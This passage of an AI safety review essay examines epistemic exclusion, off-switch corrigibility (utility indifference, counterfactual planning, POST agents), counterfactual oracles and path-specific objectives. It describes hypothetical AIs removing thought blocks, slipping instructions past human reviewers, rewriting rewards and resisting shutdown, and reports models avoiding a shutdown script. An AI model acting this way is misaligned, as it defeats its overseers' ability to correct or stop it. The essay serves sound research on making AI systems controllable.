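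Christiano rejects the step that produces the million-to-one odds. He thinks giving every copy equal weight is itself the failure of learning, and doubts that "true" and "false" apply to such beliefs in any simple way. He adds that AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that weighs all computable ways of predicting its observations, would never become that certain, because some fairly simple predictors work as if the simulation argument were wrong. No experiment can settle this dispute at present. But if he is right, the attack fails even against an AI that thinks freely about aliens, so there is no need to prevent it from doing so.

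### An AI that finds the block

Lorec (2024), in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, accepts that the danger is real but argues that an exclusion won't prevent it. Lorec imagines an AI with one narrow task, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. Its makers have given it benevolent values and blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences.

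The AI reads Vernor Vinge's science fiction story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt for a figure called the Mailman, whose replies arrive so late that he may not be on Earth. The AI realises that it, too, deals with others only at a distance and can't assume it knows who they are. Because it values its human makers, it has to check that the beings instructing it are those humans.

While thinking about this, the AI notices that its thoughts fail whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its values. It can see that its makers probably put the block there to protect it. But a hostile superintelligence that had already taken control of the AI and was posing as its makers would want the same block. The AI feels morally obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block. From then on, the makers can no longer influence how it defends itself against alien minds, and their work on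 the block has achieved nothing.

Lorec admits that this is one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. One is that the block in the story is poor. The AI can't suspect that distant superintelligences placed the block unless it can already think about them, and a more thorough block would have prevented that suspicion. The AI might still remove a better block if it suspected a hacker or a rival company. The story also assumes that the AI can edit itself and would rather do so than ask its makers about the block.

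Lorec would prefer to make sure the AI's own defences against such manipulation develop in line with human interests, since an AI would have less reason to undo those. But Lorec has "no idea how to do this", and nobody has yet invented a way.

### 222 + 222 = 555

Yudkowsky makes a related argument about corrigibility in *AGI Ruin*. He compares making an AI corrigible to taking a system that has learned the general pattern of arithmetic from many problems and getting it to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555.

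Developers could perhaps train an AI to answer that 222 + 222 = 555, but this would conflict with its other knowledge. Dividing every number by 111 turns the sum into 2 + 2 = 5. The AI could also reach 444 by adding 221 and 223, or by multiplying 111 by 4. If it had to order 222 bolts for each of two machines, it would have good reason to use one of these methods and order 444, while still replying "555" when asked for the sum. Yudkowsky thinks the trained answer would very probably break on new problems far from the training examples.

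In his view, corrigibility is a similar exception. An AI can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on. It can't bring anyone coffee, for example, if it has been switched off. Training it to accept shutdown therefore goes against a general pattern in its reasoning, unlike training it to prefer blue to green. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to cause the shutdown.

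The comparison fits an implanted belief better than it fits corrigibility. A system that checks the sum can find out that it is false, but a wish to accept correction isn't a false belief, and Yudkowsky himself says that reality doesn't correct goals the way it corrects beliefs. The wish can conflict only with the AI's other goals. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, would remove that conflict by making corrigibility the AI's only goal, though he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that this plan is "extremely dangerous" and that slowing AI development would be much wiser. Koen Holtman, who has designed agents with deliberately false planning worlds, argues that a planner need not want to remove its restrictions.

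A gap in an AI's knowledge is easier to maintain than a false belief because it contradicts nothing else the AI knows. But a mathematician with no opinion on whether 333 is prime could still work out the answer, perhaps without asking the question directly.

### Harmless thoughts that combine

*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) describes how an AI might reach a forbidden conclusion indirectly. In the story, an AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that internal mechanisms shut down any thought leading toward it, including thoughts about the operators who review its instructions.

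The AI notices that longer instructions bring disproportionately longer delays. The delays occur because the operators are reading the instructions, which they often reject. The AI has no memory of the rejections, because its developers left those cases out so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption. From the cases it does remember, it infers that a very long set of instructions has a more than 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. This gap in its knowledge makes an ordinary review look like a possible disaster, which gives the AI a strong reason to work around the other gap.

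The AI finds that unfamiliar instructions cause delays, and that the delays depend on the kind of questions the operators have been asking that day. Its thoughts then begin to fail because they are getting close to deception. A part of the AI that monitors its reasoning treats this as a technical fault and tries a method that has worked before, translating the problem into an abstract format and solving it there. The laboratory becomes a network of points and weighted lines, some of which represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. A search finds that the best path is to send about a dozen small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday.

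The AI has now planned how to slip its instructions past the reviewers without a thought that its filters recognise as deceptive. The network is a stand-in model of the operators. The filters had never had to handle such networks, and extending them to do so might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route data. When the monitoring part translates the solution back into ordinary terms, it finds that no knowledge was missing. The AI then examines itself more closely, discovers that it can't think normally about certain topics, and starts fixing this.

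Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect real AIs to think this way. He argues more generally that deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI do its task, and that a good reasoner has many ways to discover useful facts like this one. Developers can train an AI to avoid particular thoughts with little loss of ability, but training it not to combine useful ways of thinking would cripple it. He adds that early success is weak evidence, because a young AI may know only the direct routes that the filters cover.

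Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, thought that most people who hope to train honest AIs want them to report their reasoning faithfully, which goes further than penalising deception. He also asked why the AI would get around the block with something as exotic as a network search when a more mundane route would surely be closer. Soares called this a fine question. On Xu's first point, he said he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalising deception might be enough, and he expected training for faithful reports to fail in a similar way as AIs became more capable.

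A mundane route would actually support Soares's point, since filters would have even more paths to cover. The story's assumption about motives is easier to challenge. Its AI flinches from deception but doesn't care about honesty. An AI that cared about honesty as much as about its experiments would search its own plans for hidden deception, just as the AI in the story searches for hidden delays, and would treat the weekday trick as a mistake to correct. Soares's first solution is of this kind, an AI whose aims deception really would not serve. The alternative is to ensure that the AI never puts the relevant thoughts together, which he believes would take a far deeper understanding of its mind than simple penalties during training require.

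### A subject with few connections

By some of these tests, distant civilizations are the easiest subject to exclude. Arbital notes that no aliens are visible, so a gap in the AI's knowledge of them causes no wrong predictions for training to correct. In Soares's story, by contrast, delays at the laboratory keep leading the AI to think about the operators again.

An AI can still reason its way to the subject without observing aliens. If it knows how life evolved on Earth and how many other planets there are, it can easily ask whether minds arose elsewhere, and then why nobody has seen them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. If such minds exist, some may have built superintelligences. Data filtering could remove the texts that spell this out, but the AI would still know the biology and astronomy that first led people to the idea. The lack of connections therefore protects the exclusion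 much less well from a curious AI than from ordinary training.

### An AI that doesn't want to know

Yudkowsky's definition of epistemic exclusion rules out curiosity about the excluded subject, since a reflectively stable AI would "not want to model" it. People sometimes have preferences like this. A doctor running a drug trial may not know which patients are getting the drug, even though she could open the envelope that lists them. She leaves it shut because knowing would bias her judgement, and she would arrange to be ignorant again if she planned another trial. Her ignorance is reflectively stable because she wants to judge the drug fairly, and not knowing helps her do that.

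An AI could have a similar reason to avoid thinking about distant superintelligences. If it wants to serve its programmers and understands that modeling a hostile mind in detail could turn it against them, ignorance serves its goal. Lorec's AI might then have left the block in place, since removing it could expose the AI to this kind of attack. But the AI would have to trust this explanation, and checking it thoroughly would mean thinking about the subject. The AI would also need to know roughly what to avoid, as the doctor knows which envelope holds the list.

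A preference for ignorance is harder to arrange when the subject is human psychology. An AI that designs a transit network would do its job better if it understood the passengers, so it would prefer ignorance only if it was willing to accept a worse network to avoid manipulating people. Developers also need a way to instil the preference. *AGI Ruin* argues that no known training method can reliably direct a system's aims at particular things in the world, rather than at the data and rewards it receives. If that is right, developers could reward an AI for never mentioning aliens but couldn't be sure that it wanted to remain ignorant of them.

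### Two designs for a behaviorist genie

Arbital outlines two ways to build a behaviorist genie, an AI that understands matter well but may only use simple models of minds. The first is a cleanly designed AI that may be able to modify itself. It detects any problem that might lead it to model a mind and sends that problem to a set of permitted models. The AI might be allowed a somewhat richer model of its programmers than of other people, detailed enough to capture some of their intentions but not to manipulate them.

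This design needs a detector that recognises every attempt to model a human or anything humans partly affect, such as traffic, prices and laboratory delays. A detector with too narrow a definition of mind-modelling will miss the network in Soares's story, while one with too broad a definition will send most of the AI's work on Earth to the simple models. The AI must also want to keep the detector when it rewrites itself, so the design still depends on reflective stability.

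The second design uses algorithms its builders already know, and it doesn't improve itself. Human monitors identify each new subject the AI takes up and decide whether to put it on an approved list. They could leave distant superintelligences and ways of manipulating programmers off the list. Arbital suggests that this might be most of what's needed, provided the AI never gets around the list, even by accident. An AI that can't rewrite itself is also less able to remove a block it finds, though it might still build another system without the block. Soares similarly suggests approving the domains an AI may think in and alerting the operators whenever a clever new combination of ideas sharply raises its predicted chance of success.

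Both proposals need a lot of human attention. Arbital's example is an AI that tries to open a new area of human modelling once per second, with a person checking each attempt. At five minutes each, the 86,400 daily checks would take 7,200 hours, or 900 people working eight-hour days. If all the requests were dangerous and the monitors wrongly approved only one in 100,000, about six would still get through every week. The monitors also need to understand what they are approving, which is difficult with today's language models because training, not an engineer, produces their internal algorithms.

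Christiano doubts that the effort would be worthwhile. In a comment on the genie, he finds it hard to imagine an AI that people can otherwise control but that becomes dangerous once it thinks about people. He would see such a problem as a sign of a deeper fault that would cause trouble elsewhere. A genie might be an exception, because its makers would have limited how much of its power it uses, but a hostile mind that it modelled in detail would have no such limit.

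## Can an AI know the truth but plan as if it were false?

An AI may discover a gap in its knowledge and repair it, so some designers let the AI learn everything it can and alter only the world model it uses for planning. The AI is then like a traveller who knows about the rush hour but plans as though it were Sunday.

Most of these designs concern the off switch, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stop people from using it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) favours building an AI that never looks for ways around its switch over simply defending the switch better. An AI that does look is dangerous even if its makers expect it to fail, since it may be cleverer than they are. The paper compares such defences to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

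### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A very capable AI would neutralize the guard, the detonator or the explosives before doing anything else. Armstrong wanted to remove its incentive to do so.

Suppose pressing the detonator triggers a quantum measurement X, which sets off the explosives (X = 1) in all but one case in a million (X = 0). The AI's goal gives it a score u of 100 if it defects successfully and 0 if it is blown up. Overpowering the guard first takes some effort, so that plan scores 90. If the AI defects openly, the guard presses the detonator and the AI's expected score is 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001, so it will overpower the guard first.

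Armstrong replaces u with a new score v:

v = u, if X = 0 or the measurement never happens

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀), if X = 1

Here E₁ is a set of possible worlds with the same history up to the measurement, in which the explosives go off. E₀ is the matching set in which they don't, and U is the average score over a set. For open defection the correction is −0 + 100, so being blown up now also counts as 100. Open defection beats overpowering the guard by 100 to 90, so the AI defects openly and the guard can destroy it.

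Armstrong's method doesn't change the AI's beliefs. The AI knows that the explosives will almost certainly go off, but it ranks its plans as if the explosives never would. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the measurement don't depend on the probability of X. The method works even if nobody understands the AI's goal, because the correction uses whatever scores that goal assigns.

A designer could get the same behaviour by making the AI believe that X always comes out as 0. In his forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong preferred to change the score because an AI with an impossible belief might work out that people had tampered with it, and why. It would still prefer not to be blown up, so it might change the belief back.

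He had reservations about his method. He wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement because an AI that could rule out X = 0 in advance would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the correction. He expected a self-improving AI to keep the correction when it rewrote its goals, but admitted that it might not. For instance, the AI might raise the score for defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

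### No reason to keep the switch working

Soares and colleagues examined a version of this idea in a model where the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a score U_N, which may contain mistakes, for normal operation and a score U_S that rewards shutting down.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to get right. If it is too small, the agent will try to prevent the programmers from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the agent may do something alarming so that they press it. Even a well-balanced reward can go wrong later. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to gain from staying on. So the researchers add a correction f(a), which depends on the agent's first action a:

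U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The correction replaces the score the agent expects after a shutdown with the score it would have expected without one. The agent's expected score for a first action a is then E[U_N | not pressed, a], whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore chooses its first action exactly as it would if it were sure nobody would press the button, but it still shuts down if somebody does.

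This agent has no reason to keep its shutdown working. Suppose it is writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and a function that stops the machines when somebody presses the button would take one extra minute to write. The agent won't write it, even if U_S includes a huge penalty for machines that keep running after a shutdown, because the correction offsets any penalty the agent expects. It also has no reason to keep shutdown working when it acquires new hardware or rewrites its own code.

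The agent can also gain by having the button pressed. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if the coin lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given "not pressed" would be 10. The correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

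Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires that an AI with such a design want to preserve the switch, not want to prevent anyone from pressing it, and not want to cause anyone to press it. The agent with the building machinery fails the first requirement, and the agent with the arm fails the last. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong presents a later version, an indifferent agent with no motive to manipulate the process by which people give it new values. Soares and colleagues report that this version gives the agent a reason to preserve its shutdown but still makes it take bad gambles, as if it had false beliefs.

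### A learned world and a planning world

The agent builds the arm because it reasons from the condition that nobody presses the button. Since the arm presses the button when the coin lands tails, that condition implies the coin landed heads, which is what the agent wants. Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix this. A counterfactual planner would ask what happens if the button has no effect. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, nothing happens, and the agent still scores 0, so it gains nothing by building the arm.

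In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds a family of agents on this principle. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, refers to hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving.) Each agent uses its observations to learn a function L that predicts how the real world responds to its actions. It then uses L to construct a planning world, which differs from the real one in a way the designers chose. The agent works out which policy scores best in the planning world and performs that policy's next action in the real world. It repeats this process at each time step with a new planning world.

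Holtman's simplest example is an agent with a short time horizon. It will run indefinitely, but it plans as if the world ends after N steps. If N covers one week, the agent won't build a machine that takes a month to make up for the resources used to build it. Its overseers have fewer long-term schemes to look for, and mistakes in its reward function about the distant future do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit this short-sightedness if they ever had to fight the agent.

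Another agent has three safety interlocks. It stops permanently if somebody presses an emergency button, if it has run for a set time, or if its own expected score exceeds a limit. The last interlock guards against a sudden jump in power, since an agent that expects to achieve far more than before has probably become far more capable. None of the interlocks exists in the planning world. The button works in the real world, but in the planning world people can press it and the agent keeps running. The agent therefore has no direct control incentive over the button, which means that influencing the button isn't a way to get a higher score.

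### Ten paperclips or 10^10,000

People rarely write a good reward function on the first try. Holtman imagines owners who want to make people happy and start by rewarding their agent for the number of people smiling. When the agent finds a drug that makes people smile, the owners have to correct the reward function. So he adds an input terminal that lets them send the agent a new one while it runs.

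The terminal creates a new danger because the agent can use it to replace its reward function. Suppose the current function counts new paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or install a function that always returns 10^10,000. Installing the new function produces no paperclips in the first step. If the agent values a point in the next step at 0.9 of a point now, its expected scores over two steps are as follows.

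| Planning world | Make paperclips | Rewrite the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Next step scored by whatever function is then in the terminal | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10^10,000 |
| Next step scored by the function in the terminal now | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

In the first row, the agent rewrites its reward. It would do so even if people guarded the terminal and it had only a 1% chance of defeating them, because 1% of that number is still enormous.

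Holtman gets the second row by redrawing a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. The original planning world has a terminal signal for each time step, I₀, I₁, I₂ and so on, and an arrow runs from each signal to the reward for that step. He makes the arrows from I₁, I₂ and later signals start at I₀ instead, and he deletes the arrows from the signals to the agent's actions. The planning agent can still change I₁, but doing so no longer affects any reward. Both actions have the same effect on the second step, and making paperclips is better in the first step, so the agent makes paperclips.

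The owners can still correct the agent. If they type in a new function, that function becomes I₀ in the next planning world, and the agent pursues it from then on. The agent never plans for such a change, so it has no direct incentive to cause or prevent one.

Holtman had earlier defined an agent with exactly the same behaviour by adding a balancing term to its reward, much as Armstrong did. Holtman prefers the planning world because the diagram makes it easy to see that the incentive is missing, whereas showing this with the balancing term required dense proofs.

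### How the button can still fail

Removing the direct incentive leaves indirect ones. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips, and whose stop button does nothing in its planning world, might consider threatening to kill people unless they help. The people in the planning world are accurate models of real people, so they think the button works and would press it before giving in. The threat is therefore more likely to succeed if the agent first blocks their way to the button. If the agent predicts that its overseers would always reach the button in time, it has no reason to try. If it expects to win easily, its expected score may exceed the limit, and then the interlock stops it before it acts. Between these two cases, the plan may score high enough for the agent to choose it but not high enough to trigger the interlock.

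The planning world can also produce conflicts that wouldn't occur in reality. In simulations of Holtman's earlier agent, the people in the planning world had no working terminal and physically attacked the agent. He reports that this had complicated and counterintuitive effects on how the real agent behaved. The designers had changed one fact, but the modelled people responded to it, which changed other predictions too.

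Errors in the learned model are another risk. If L is wrong about which cable powers the button, the best action in the planning world may accidentally disable the real button. Many learning agents also try random actions to gather information, and one of these could hit the interlock. Holtman says engineers can reduce these risks but can't prove they are zero, so a powerful agent needs several independent safeguards.

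Rerouting the arrows only makes the agent indifferent to the terminal's signal. The terminal is still made of metal, which the agent could use to make paperclips. Holtman proposes placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of scrap nearby, so that the agent can always get metal more easily elsewhere. Path-specific objectives, a more general way of telling an agent to ignore some effects of its actions, have the same problem.

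The agent might also build a second agent to help it. Interlocks are useless in the planning world, so the agent has no reason to put any in its helper. The limit on expected score covers the combined power of both, and may stop the first agent before it finishes building the helper. But a helper that is already running will keep going after the first agent stops. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping such sub-agents unsolved.

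### Does the acting agent want to remove its interlocks?

Holtman argues that the agent has no incentive to disable its stop button, because the paperclip goal and the working button belong to two different agents. The agent in the planning world is rewarded for making paperclips, but it has no working button that could stop it. The real-world agent does have a working button, but it only carries out the actions that the planner selects and has no paperclip goal of its own. The objection that a clever enough agent would see through the setup and try to remove the button treats these two agents as one. If the real agent must have a goal, it can be given one point each time it does what its policy prescribes, and it already earns the maximum score.

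Holtman is right about the program he specifies, which never compares a future in which the button works with one in which it doesn't. The design also avoids the pressure training puts on false beliefs, because the learned function L needn't contain any. L predicts how the world responds to the agent's actions and can be as accurate as the evidence allows. The agent uses the false assumption, that it will keep acting after somebody presses the button, only when it plans.

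The goal of following its own policy adds little to the argument because, as Holtman points out, such a reward function can make any behaviour look rational, including tearing out the button. The safety depends on keeping every decision inside the planning world. Engineers can do this if the agent has a separate planner whose inputs they control, but a language model has no known component of this kind. A system that also studies its own reasoning, like the one in Soares's story about the laboratory, might notice that events keep departing from its plans whenever somebody presses a button, then treat the assumption as a bug and correct it. Holtman's agents could also learn a model of their own decision-making, but he never uses such a model to build the planning world.

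His argument also falls short of what a safe off switch requires. The acting agent has no motive to remove its interlocks, but it has no motive to keep them either. It won't repair a broken button, and it will melt one down if that is the easiest way to get metal. Soares and colleagues found the same defect in the indifferent agent.

### An oracle that expects no readers

The same technique can apply to an AI that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict a company's profit next year and reward it for being right. Investors will act on its answer, so the oracle may do best by giving a self-fulfilling forecast. A very capable oracle might write an answer that persuades its users to release it.

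*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read its answer. In a small, random fraction of cases, called erasures, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome F, compares it with the oracle's answer o, and gives the oracle a reward such as −(F − o)². In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

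The oracle can get a reward only when its answer is erased, so it does best by answering E(F | erasure), its expectation of F in a world where the answer stays hidden. It gains nothing from writing a persuasive message, because nobody reads the message in the cases that affect its reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw this as two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, but the oracle's reward depends entirely on the other, so it has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

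Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a published forecast and the network predicted 6, publishing that prediction raised its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its answers were hidden but never did when they were public.

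So the answers mislead whenever reading them changes the outcome. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that anyone who asks such a question already knows they will read the answer, so the oracle describes the wrong world, one in which nobody reads it. The paper argues for asking instead what will happen once somebody has read the answer. But that question can have several correct answers. If depositors believe whatever the oracle tells them about a bank, either "it will collapse" or "it will survive" may come true once the oracle says it, so the oracle's choice of answer determines whether the bank survives.

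A warning is most useful when it is based on a false world model, one in which nobody acts on the warning. Suppose an oracle predicts that a flood will kill 500 people, so the town builds a barrier and nobody dies. The forecast was false, but the town learned from it what would happen if it did nothing. Holtman likewise says that people who ask about risks want self-defeating prophecies.

Other questions need more care. If doctors ask an oracle whether a new treatment will work, its answer is informative only if they actually test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. Otherwise the oracle has no result to compare its answer with. The doctors also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

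Holtman's version never actually erases the oracle's answer. In its planning world, people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle displays in reality. The learning system therefore has to predict how people react to a blank screen without any examples of such reactions. Holtman suggests using past cases in which people read the answer to an unrelated question, which would have given them as little relevant information as a blank screen.

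### Agents that ignore how long they will run

The most active recent work of this kind comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley and his collaborators. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent may prefer a five-hour run that makes 20 paperclips to one that makes 10, but it has no preference between a five-hour run and a two-hour run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises its expected score while ignoring how probable each length is.

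Suppose the agent could spend one paperclip's worth of effort on blocking its off switch. It would then make one fewer paperclip whether it ran for two hours or five. The only benefit is a better chance of running for five hours, which the agent ignores, so it leaves the switch alone. Unlike Armstrong's agent, which plans as though shutdown will never happen, this one can still take into account what it would achieve if somebody stopped it after two hours.

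*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The training method, DReST, rewards an agent for collecting as many coins as it can in a run of a given length and for choosing randomly between run lengths. The agents learned to do both.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. On new grids, its agents scored 11% or 18% higher than baseline agents on "Usefulness", depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers then put language models in an unfamiliar situation where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down.

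| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

The training clearly carried over to situations it hadn't covered. But an agent of the kind Thornley describes would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, and these models still did so with a probability of about a quarter.

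Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such agents give up too much performance for safety. The "usefulness" measure used by Cullen and colleagues compares an agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. Suppose a short run offers one coin, and pressing a button gives a longer run with 100 coins. An agent that picks a length at random and then collects every coin gets a perfect score, but it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

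Thorstad also doubts that we need to accept this drawback, because an agent that cares about people should see an urgent request to shut down as evidence that something terrible may happen if it continues, and so should want to stop. He discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by giving clearer instructions.

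Little was at stake in those maths problems, as Thorstad notes, so they offer little evidence about an agent with a strong goal of its own. His argument also assumes that the agent cares about the right thing. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that aims to maximise people's inner feeling of satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more of that feeling, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

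## What happens to the things an AI cannot see or is told to ignore?

An agent that ignores its off switch may melt the switch down for metal. The same kind of accident can happen to people, their opinions, and anything else designers leave out of an AI's planning.

An AI may predict that its plan will knock somebody into a river but give this no weight, because its designers told it to ignore where people are standing. Another AI may have no concept of a person and predict only that an obstacle will move. An engineer who reads the first AI's forecasts can still see that someone will end up in the river, but the second AI's forecasts show only a moving obstacle.

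### Why tell an AI to ignore something?

An AI that recommends articles and earns a point for each click can raise its score by making its readers' tastes more predictable, because predictable readers click more often. Rewarding the AI for leaving readers with good tastes would require somebody to specify which tastes are good.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call the readers' preferences a delicate state, meaning a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. The reward may be hard to write because there is no defensible ranking of the possibilities, as with political beliefs, or because the designers have a ranking but can't describe it reliably. The agent may be able to alter the mechanism meant to punish it. The law may forbid aiming at a particular outcome, such as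 a market price. Or the designers may want a division of roles, like that of judges who apply the law without regard to its political consequences.

Even if the reward leaves out preferences and counts only clicks, the recommender has a control incentive over preferences. Preferences affect clicks, so influencing them is a means to a higher score. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, introduced a way to find such incentives in arrow diagrams like Holtman's. A control incentive over preferences is possible only if arrows lead from the agent's action to the preferences and from there to the score. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that an agent may not act on such an incentive. The risk grows with how far ahead the agent plans, since no recommender can get a reader addicted in a single step.

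### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues break the chain by changing how the agent scores its options. For each action, the agent asks how well it would do if the action had all its usual effects except those that pass through the delicate state:

path-specific score of a = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

Here U is the ordinary score, a is the action under consideration, and Z is the delicate state. Z_ā is the delicate state that would have followed some default action ā. An ordinary agent would use Z_a, the state that action a would produce. Since Z_ā is the same whichever action the agent considers, changing the delicate state can't improve the score.

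The designers have to estimate Z_ā. They can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how the state usually changes, or assume it stays the same. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

In a toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there too late and is worth 1 point. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and scores 10. A designer who had foreseen this could subtract 11 points for the push, which would reduce the score to −1 and make the long path better. But the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write that penalty.

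The modified agent scores every plan as if the person stayed put. Pushing the person and then taking the short path is worth nothing, because the person is still in the way in the agent's calculation. So the agent takes the long path and scores 1.

The two agents also differ in what they intend, under a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner restated in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). An agent intends an effect if a different plan would serve it just as well once the effect was guaranteed to happen anyway. The ordinary agent would willingly skip the push if the person were about to fall in, so it intends to get the person into the river.

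Farquhar and colleagues then gave the modified agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. The agent then calculates as if the person will stay there. The short path is now open, so the agent takes it.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average score | Average score with 11 subtracted for a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
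| Modified | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Modified, sometimes random | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short path after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last two figures in the bottom row differ by 0.53, about a twentieth of 11, so the accident happens in roughly one run in 20. Farquhar and colleagues think taking the short path afterwards is often what we want, because the agent is adapting to a situation it didn't aim for. But the agent has no more incentive to help the person than to push them. If the example included a rope, throwing it would take time and earn nothing, since the score treats the person's place in the river as settled.

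### Harm without a motive

Suppose somebody is fishing beside the long path, and the agent's cart is wide enough to knock her into the water. The modified agent has no motive to knock her in, but it also has no reason to steer around her. Removing the motive makes an agent safe only if the thing it ignores is a stable state, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being dropped or used as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes users type out a delete command protects their files from accidental deletion but not from an intruder.

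They tested their method on a simulated recommendation service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click on an article visit more often, and every user becomes a little more interested in whatever the service shows them. The recommenders learn from the clicks, and every 10 steps the simulation replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become easy to predict. To remove that advantage, the researchers calculated the selection scores as if the recommenders had not influenced their users' preferences. They still let the recommenders win users' loyalty, and regarded that loyalty as a fair reward for good service.

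Across 100 runs of the simulation with different random seeds, all three ways of estimating the undisturbed preferences slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even recommenders that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users came to like what they saw. Accurate recommenders cause more, since they keep showing a user the same favourite topic. An older method, which keeps moving recommenders to new groups of users, slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and their users' tastes then drifted further.

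The researchers built this instability into the simulation, so the results don't measure how fast real readers' tastes change. But they show that an agent can keep changing something after its motive for doing so is gone.

Stability is also hard to prove, because no number of harmless runs can rule out a harmful accident later. If some behaviour can harm the state, the designers have to show that the agent won't find it by accident while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already withstand many competing attempts to influence them. But they also say that the article a reader with a certain outlook finds most interesting might be the one that radicalises him. A recommender would then radicalise readers simply by looking for interesting articles.

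### Is it better to count the effect?

A designer worried about such accidents might let the agent count its effects on people's preferences after all. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is difficult, using the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, because the total is above zero from the third theory on.

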